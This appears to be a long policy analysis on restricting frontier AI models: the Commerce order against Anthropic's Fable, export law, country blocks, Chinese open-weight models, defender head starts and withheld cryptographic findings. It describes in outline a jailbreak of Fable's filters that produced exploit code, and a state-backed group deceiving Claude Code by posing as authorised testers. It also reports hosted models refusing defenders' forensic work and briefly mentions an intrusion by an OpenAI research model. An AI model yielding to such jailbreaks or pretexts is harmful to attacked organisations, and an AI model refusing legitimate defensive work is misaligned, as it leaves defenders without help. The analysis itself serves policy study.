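Commerce did not publish its reasons, and the two sides described the problem very differently. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's filters. He described the result as a working cyber weapon. He said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted only after the company refused.

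The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

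Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The two accounts may also be partly compatible, because a jailbreak that reveals only minor flaws can still suggest that a more serious jailbreak exists. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

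Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

Others doubted that foreigners were the main concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Fable off the market for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. An official had told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. On this reading, the government used a nationality rule because export law lets Commerce control transfers to foreigners but not ordinary sales to Americans. Some people instead suspected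 that the government had a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the government left comparable models alone.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. They were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, such as power grids, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The arrangement was workable because Anthropic only had to admit a list of known customers, and did not have to identify the foreigners among millions of people it didn't know.

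On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. It had received no export order.

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned for users worldwide the next day after an absence of nearly three weeks. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming, which made the model slightly less useful for everybody.

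### Did equal models elsewhere defeat the order?

Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The order did not cover GPT-5.5, which had completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Cody concludes that the order did little for national security, gave OpenAI an advantage, and deprived American defenders of one of their best tools.

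This is a good objection to the order as a response to Amazon's particular finding. If Haiku could write the same code, blocking Fable kept that code from nobody. But the objection is weaker as an argument about the whole model. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so a jailbreak that unlocked all of that ability in Fable would have given attackers help they could not get from GPT-5.5.

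The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had built its new filter and promised closer cooperation on testing. Negotiation therefore explains the timing of the reversal at least as well as the availability of foreign or rival models does.

The order did have drawbacks while it lasted. Security experts, including people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, told the government that the order was "dangerous" because it hindered work to protect the internet, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban* (2026). Foreign customers also learned that they could lose an American service on a Friday evening. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that some would come to see Chinese models as an attractive back-up. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) likewise wrote in an August letter that the administration's unpredictable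 approach strengthened the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

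Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the government had reason to worry about those services, but they know of no precedent for using such a rule to require licences for people in every country.

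The hardest legal question is what Anthropic would have exported. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly, and might bar some of the researchers who were needed to repair the filters.

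An individual answer from a model might also be an export, because the Export Administration Regulations cover technical information regardless of who or what wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes how the Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers. Asked straightforward questions, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled weapons data in at least one category. Nobody checked the answers by building anything from them.

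If such answers are exports, the company that runs the model is probably the exporter, since it decides who gets access and what the filters block. It could not always rely on the exclusion for published information, because a private answer to one customer is not a publication, and a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published. The company would also need to know each user's location and nationality. A document it can freely send to a Canadian in Canada may need a licence for a South African in the United States and may be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

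Lutnick's letter, though, required a licence for the models themselves rather than for particular answers, so Commerce has to treat access as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this is doubtful. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But this applies only if the company releases the technology, which normally means that the foreigner gets to see or receive it. A Fable user sends a question and gets text back without seeing the weights or the code.

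The Bureau of Industry and Security had already taken a similar view in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote use of software on someone else's server is not an export of the software. The cloud industry has relied on these opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control remote access. The bureau probably lacks that power now, since there would otherwise be little need for the law.

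Commerce could reply that access does let a customer take something away, because a rival can distil a model from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, letting someone converse with a model probably doesn't count as releasing it, even if they could distil it.

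The critics seem to have the better argument on the wording of the rules. But the 2018 export-control law exempts decisions under it from much of the usual court review, so a challenger probably has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers altogether. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had done so. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court a reason not to decide the question.

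The order may influence companies even if it was unlawful. Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignore the voluntary review. A developer that expects to lose its main product for three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate, whether or not it would eventually win in court.

### What happens when a government or company blocks a country?

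A rule based on location is much easier to apply than one based on nationality, because a website can block internet addresses that belong to a given country. Users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer in another country.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian visitors from ChatGPT and restored access four weeks later, after making changes. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly GitHub output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides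 its users' locations.

The researchers could not see which programmers had used ChatGPT, so some may have recovered by going back to their old methods. The size of the drop is also uncertain. In a 2024 paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky found a more mixed result in data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The increase in attempts to evade the block is probably the more reliable finding here.

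Scientists in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, such as China and Russia, have used it anyway. In *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) searched the abstracts of scientific preprints for words that early versions of ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve". They estimated that authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that the share was higher in countries without legal access than in those with it. This was true even before Chinese scientists had a widely available legal alternative.

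The study is good evidence that a country block did not keep ChatGPT from educated people with a practical use for it. The higher share doesn't mean that the restriction encouraged use, however. Many scientists in China and Russia write in a second language, which gives them more reason to want help with their English. They might have used ChatGPT even more if they could have signed up normally.

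Removing a block can also have little effect on people who don't care about the blocked content. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing China's internet censorship. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers also encouraged some students for four months, including with small rewards for answering questions about blocked news. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, which suggests that many had not known they would value it.

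The Beijing students would probably have been keener on an AI model that helps with homework or programming than on foreign news. Still, the three studies fit together fairly well. A country block mostly affects people with a weak interest in what it hides. Italian programmers and Chinese scientists wanted ChatGPT for their work, and many of them found a way to use it. Most of the Beijing students had little desire for foreign news and did not look for it even when access was free.

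None of the studies is about attackers, but one case suggests that attackers behave like the scientists. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 companies and government bodies, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. The group pretended to be a security firm doing authorised tests, which Cody describes as deceiving the model rather than breaking through a technical barrier. A nationality rule would not have helped much, because the group was already lying about who it was.

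The developer of a hosted model can at least close such a group's accounts once it notices the attack.

### American proposals against Chinese models

The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models for ordinary companies or individuals. In 2025, officials considered several ways to discourage their use, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department could have put Chinese developers on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans cannot send controlled goods or technology without a licence. It also drafted rules under its powers to protect domestic supply chains. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Other officials stopped these plans because they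 feared that regulation would hold back innovation.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the debate. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that covertly distil American models on an industrial scale.

Companies quickly organised against restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid premature limits on open models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as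 those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They wanted the government to address unlawful copying of closed models with narrower laws.

The letter defends open weights in general and does not specifically ask for access to Chinese ones. Nearly 200 startups did ask for that, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). They warned that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic. Both groups have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and the startups would have to pay more for closed ones. Their self-interest is a reason to be careful with their estimates of the damage, but it doesn't make the security argument wrong.

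Congress has so far focused on the government's own purchases. The defence act for 2026 bans the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, unless the Secretary of Defense grants a waiver (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). In July 2026, Senator Cotton (2026) proposed extending the ban to more Chinese models and to contractors for every federal agency.

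Two later proposals would go about as far, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Neither had become law by October. In a November report, two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

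### What could the government enforce?

The proposals would reach different people, as the table shows.

| Measure | Companies using the model | Hosts in the United States | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement bar | Strong for federal contractors, little effect on others | Covers only what they sell to the government | None |
| Entity List | Limits what they can send the developer | Same | Very little |
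| Financial sanctions | Stop payments and contracts with the developer | Stop hosting agreements with the developer | Hard to enforce for free downloads |
| Liability for hosts | Fewer hosted copies to rent | Strong | None for people who run their own copy |

A procurement ban is the easiest restriction to enforce, because the government can write the ban into its contracts and stop paying suppliers that break it. Suppliers with large federal contracts would probably drop Chinese models entirely, since maintaining a separate product for other customers costs money.

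Even then, an agency may not know which models are in the products it has bought. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Cursor, a programming tool that defence contractors use, has an agent based on Kimi, according to Cotton's letter. The committee therefore recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

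The Senate bill would also cover models substantially derived from a banned one by further training, compression, merging or distillation. An inspector who has both files can often recognise a compressed copy, because its numbers are close to the original's. Distillation leaves no such trace in the weights, so an agency would mostly have to trust what the supplier said and punish the supplier if a former employee or an audit revealed a lie.

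Putting Chinese developers on the Entity List seems unlikely to cut off American access to their open-weight models, although Axios wrote that it would effectively cut off access to the developers' models. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading a free file sends it almost nothing. Z.ai, which the House report calls Zhipu, is on the list, and Americans can still download its models. Cautious companies might still avoid a listed developer altogether.

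Financial sanctions could do more, because they can forbid Americans to do business with a company at all. Under K3's licence, a large company that sells access to the model must first sign an agreement with Moonshot AI. Sanctions could make that agreement illegal, so the largest American cloud companies could not lawfully sell access to K3. But a student or small firm that downloads the weights needs no agreement and makes no payment. American sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", which, according to the Harvard essay, might cover Fable and its answers. Someone who downloaded Chinese weights could try the same argument.

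Making hosts liable would have the largest effect on ordinary users, since most people can run a model as big as K3 only on someone else's machines. It could come close to a ban on hosting, because a host would have to guarantee the security of trillions of numbers it cannot read. Cotton himself writes that audits for hidden backdoors give only limited assurance. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For Chinese models in the United States, the most obvious chokepoints are the large hosts. Users could still use a host abroad, but an American hospital or bank probably wouldn't send its records there just to save money.

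Enforcement against individuals would be very weak. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights. Even if the government made Hugging Face remove them, other copies would remain. A downloaded model can run on a private computer without an outside connection, so officials would have to search the machine to find it, and they could not do that to millions of people.

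Governments have options between banning foreign models and leaving them alone. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) favours mandatory safety testing for models from any country. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) rejects both a ban and ignoring the risks. A bank could use test results to decide which Chinese models to avoid. A failed test would not remove a published model from the internet, but it would give American hosts a reason to stop offering it.

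How much weak enforcement matters depends on what the government is trying to prevent. The House chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen worry that companies could come to depend on Chinese suppliers and that the models could have hidden faults. These problems affect the models' users, so it helps if most large companies comply, even if thousands of hobbyists don't.

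The same rules would do very little to stop people from using Chinese models to attack others. The House report also describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule about federal contracts would probably not deter someone willing to break into a bank, and an attacker outside the United States could download the model without breaking any American law.

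## Does withholding a model help if others will release its equal?

Developers who publish powerful models often say that holding them back would achieve nothing, because somebody else will soon release an equal one. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) similarly argues that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain open-weight models and may push people towards unsupervised services. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is weak evidence about dangerous models, since an office worker denied one chatbot can easily find another.

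When a developer withholds a model, others often do release its equal. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. OpenAI released the largest version itself 264 days after the announcement.

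The delay may still have had an effect, even though students copied the model. Withholding a model is pointless only if everyone who matters would immediately have an equal substitute, including well-funded attackers, casual attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders. If any of these groups would have to wait, withholding has some effect, which may be good or bad.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the fact that others will publish. If ten laboratories have the same dangerous result and each expects another to publish it, all ten may publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

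One objection to the rule is that a company in California doesn't decide for the whole field. Moonshot AI will publish its weights whatever an American rival prefers, and a rival that ignores this will misjudge what its own restraint achieves. But developers do influence each other. The Brown students copied GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it, and the microbiologists of 1974 stopped their experiments because their colleagues had agreed to stop too. The rule seems reasonable within a group whose members influence each other, but it is a poor guide to dealing with a developer that would publish regardless.

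### Who gets a substitute first?

Commey treats the wait for a substitute as random. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, find one at a rate of λ_S per year, whether by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or downloading a rival's. Ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteer programmers, find one at a rate of λ_D. The chance that a member of either group has a substitute by time *t* is

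1 − e^(−λ*t*)

with that group's rate as λ. His baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders have a substitute. He chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

To compare the groups over the whole future, Commey adds up the time each spends with the capability, counting later years for less at a discount rate ρ. Someone who gets a substitute at time *T* has e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ discounted years of use. Averaged over all possible waits, this comes to

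λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

The result rises with λ, so withholding favours adversaries exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With his discount rate of 0.35, adversaries have 2.09 discounted years and defenders have 1.90, a difference of about two months.

Releasing the model would help whoever was still waiting for its equal. After one year, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still be waiting, so release would add more to the defenders. But if the adversaries' rate λ_S were 0.2 and the defenders' rate λ_D were 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders.

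None of this settles whether to publish. Casual attackers can't steal weights or distil a model, so a release gives nearly all of them something new. A model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. Commey says explicitly that either problem could outweigh what defenders gain.

He also assumes that the rates stay constant, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that each group finds one independently of the other. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because an open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Suppose that, in addition to the baseline routes, a rival publishes an equal model after six months on average. This adds 2 to both rates and cuts the adversaries' advantage from withholding from two months to nine days. So if a rival is likely to release an equal model, withholding matters less to everyone, including the defenders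 it was supposed to harm.

For hacking abilities, the baseline waits of more than a year also look too long. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by only four to seven months, although getting an open model working can take longer.

### When a defender needed an open model

In July 2026 Hugging Face's staff investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's research model, using AI agents to go through more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. According to Commey, they first tried hosted commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, without sending the evidence to an outside model provider.

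This supports the worry that restrictions can hinder defenders during an attack. But GLM-5.2 was already public, so it would have made very little difference to Hugging Face if one more developer had withheld an equal model. Hugging Face also had the chips and engineers to run GLM-5.2, which a hospital under attack probably would not have. This was a single incident, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such requests.

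Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own machines. As an alternative, Commey suggests that providers of hosted models open an emergency mode to identified responders for a particular case. Either arrangement would help defenders without anyone publishing a new model.

### What does one more release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose judging open models by their marginal risk. This is the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. The assessment has six steps:

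1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

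They also judged the marginal risk in two examples. They rated it low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automatic tools, defenders could use the same AI models, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models for this. They rated it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could train an open image model on photographs of a particular person, and many people already had. Nobody can recall either kind of model, so the ratings differed because of what attackers could do before the models were released and how well defenders could respond.

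The 2024 judgement about software flaws is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues said that it depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved. Since then GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, has built working attacks on Firefox. The method still works, but someone has to repeat the assessment whenever the models change.

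Small marginal risks can also add up to a large total. If each new release increases the number of people able to carry out some attack by 10%, every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, but after ten releases the number is 2.6 times as high. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both the defence that a publication adds only a little and the argument that others will publish anyway.

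Kapoor and colleagues allow for other comparisons, including hypothetical ones, so a government could compare a world with all ten releases to a world with none. That is the right comparison for a government considering an industry-wide rule, but a single developer can prevent only its own 10%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the benefits of a release and any dangers nobody has thought of yet.

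### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and publish it later. For this to work, they have to put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release at time τ. Let μ be the rate at which the defenders finish. The probability density of their finishing at time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λ_S*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment before τ gives

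∫₀^τ μe^(−μ*t*) e^(−λ_S*t*) d*t* = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Suppose defenders take six months on average (μ = 2), adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year (λ_S = 0.95), and the developer publishes after half a year. The chance of a useful head start is then about 52%. Waiting a full year to publish raises it to 64%, while doubling the defenders' speed and still publishing after half a year raises it to 74%. If the developer never published, the chance at the original speed would still not exceed 68%, because adversaries would sometimes find a substitute before the defenders finished.

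The formula describes one typical deployment, so 52% does not mean that half of all hospitals would be safe. Commey leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders.

He also compares giving defenders a head start with three other policies: permanent control, immediate release with safeguards that users can remove, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Removable safeguards can be worth having because they still deter some casual users. He tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and permanent control's share rises to 32.3% when he lets the assumptions vary more widely. The conditions that favor each policy are more informative than the shares. Permanent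 control does best when casual misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

### What the early users of Mythos got fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It did not plan to publish the weights afterwards. Anthropic argued at the time that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It later added about 150 vetted organisations in more than 15 countries, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expanding Mythos Access to 150 New Organizations*.

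Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that by 22 May the first partners were finding flaws faster than people could verify, report and patch them. By early summer, Anthropic and its partners had reported 1,596 flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 97 (6%), according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Fixing 6% of the reported flaws looks slow compared with Commey's baseline. At his rate of μ = 2.5, defenders would fix about 19% of flaws within a month of learning about them. The 6% figure would match that rate only if the typical report was about nine days old. Some reports probably were that recent, but the programme had been running since early April.

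The organisations with access to Mythos were often not the ones that had to write the patches. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who suddenly had a pile of reports to check. Mozilla could fix its own bugs quickly because it had both access and paid engineers. Many projects would therefore benefit more from extra people to fix bugs than from more early access. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion. When it expanded the programme, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

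Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to understand its figures. He also said Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws, and defenders' head start was smaller than it looked. He may be right about individual flaws, but Mythos Preview brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability in the British government's tests.

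Defenders' head start with Mythos Preview lasted only about four months. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits.

OpenAI adopted a similar policy in September. It said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

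### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears and when it spreads widely. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models from malicious people indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards.

She distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed level of ability. A government can track the few companies able to train the best model, but a terrorist needs only a model good enough for one attack, and such a model gets cheaper to train every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

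Real nuclear controls have taken great effort even without that problem. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

Toner would therefore use the buffer to prepare. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power and water companies improve their security. Delaying open releases or forecasting a dangerous ability earlier also lengthens the buffer, so she supports some withholding, as long as people use the time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had likewise argued that controlling who develops and gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

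The buffer may be too short for any of this. Hospitals hit by WannaCry had not installed a free patch, and rebuilding an old computer network takes much longer than open models now take to catch up. Toner accepts that AI could advance too quickly for society to adapt, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She argues that even then, preparing would achieve more than trying to restrict access forever.

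That reply is convincing for abilities that will spread anyway, but it depends on starting early. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Many of these companies sell AI or security services and would gain if customers took the warning seriously. The letter came more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so much of the buffer for that model's abilities had gone.

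Toner thinks defenders can stay ahead to some extent in some cases by using the newest model against attackers with older ones, though some people think this will always work. Mythos was the newest model in April, and its users still found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A developer can also warn people about a danger without publishing the knowledge behind it. Whether a warning is enough depends on what defenders need. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a programmer can patch it within weeks and send the patch to every user, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. They contrast this with a 2003 paper on how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. That paper had less to offer defenders because the only complete remedy was to replace the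 lock system, which is expensive.

Publication helps some attackers more than others. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it themselves.

On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, but in the statement they withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

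In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little. The December weaknesses, however, are in cryptography that people rely on now.

Withholding the method makes more sense here than withholding a whole model. A hospital can protect itself by switching to the new standards, without knowing how the attack works. It needs only the warning, which the companies and the government have given. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

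The separate discoveries are fairly good evidence that a third laboratory could find the same weaknesses. But both companies have access to a great deal of computing power and read the same research, so their discoveries are weaker evidence of how soon a smaller laboratory would succeed. The announcement may also help a rival, who now knows there is something to find. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption. This advice narrows the search, although a rival would probably have looked there first.

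How much the secrecy achieves depends on how fast organisations switch and how fast adversaries find the weakness. Suppose an organisation takes two years on average to switch, and an adversary takes one year on average to find the weakness and make it usable. Under the formula for a defenders' head start with no public release, the organisation has only a one-in-three chance of finishing first. Switching also doesn't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded to decrypt later, so secrecy can only delay when those messages are read.

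Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to judge the danger. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that speculation grew increasingly dire, including rumours that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies could have reduced the speculation by naming the affected algorithms, but that would also have told attackers where to look.

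Government officials went further and asked the companies to pause work on this kind of mathematics, according to an Axios article that the LessWrong user interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. It was unclear whether all the companies paused. One fear was that China could steal the results.

Anthropic and OpenAI used a version of the argument about rivals to oppose limits on such research, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), in which the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries within national borders or a few AI companies. She supports caution in disclosing these discoveries but not slowing the research. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies prefer not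 to face restrictions.

The companies' position is still consistent. If they had stopped looking, a rival might have found the weaknesses first, and nobody would have been warned. They can keep the method secret and still give the warning. The timing was also fortunate, because engineers were already replacing the older encryption. In a passage that Willison (2026) posted in July, before anyone had announced the new weaknesses, the writer argued that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking codes.

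The fear of theft is a better argument for a pause, since an adversary who stole the method would get the attack without the years of work. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Outsiders can't check whether those protections would stop a state.

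## Which AI capabilities can be restricted at all?

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to keep their cryptographic attacks secret, because nobody has published the same attacks and people can protect themselves without the details. Few other AI abilities meet both conditions. Restricting an ability may work for years or achieve nothing, and five questions help to predict which.

1. Is an equal already public?
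2. How many actors could produce one, and can they agree not to publish it?
3. Does making or using it take scarce physical inputs?
4. Can people use it without getting the file?
5. Does causing harm take a later step that somebody can guard?

Each question comes from a case where the answer mattered. PGP was already abroad when prosecutors investigated Zimmermann, so the prosecutors could no longer keep it from anyone who wanted it. Countries that had a bomb design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas anyone with a home computer could run PGP. Anthropic could switch off Fable because it had never released the weights. A copy of EternalBlue did not work on a patched computer.

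If an equal is public, it is too late to control the file, and governments can only control the scarce inputs and guard the later steps. If no equal is public, the number of possible producers largely determines how long a restriction will last. Suppose *n* developers could each make an equal and would publish it at a rate of λ per year, and *k* of them agree not to. The average wait until somebody publishes is

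1 / ((*n* − *k*)λ)

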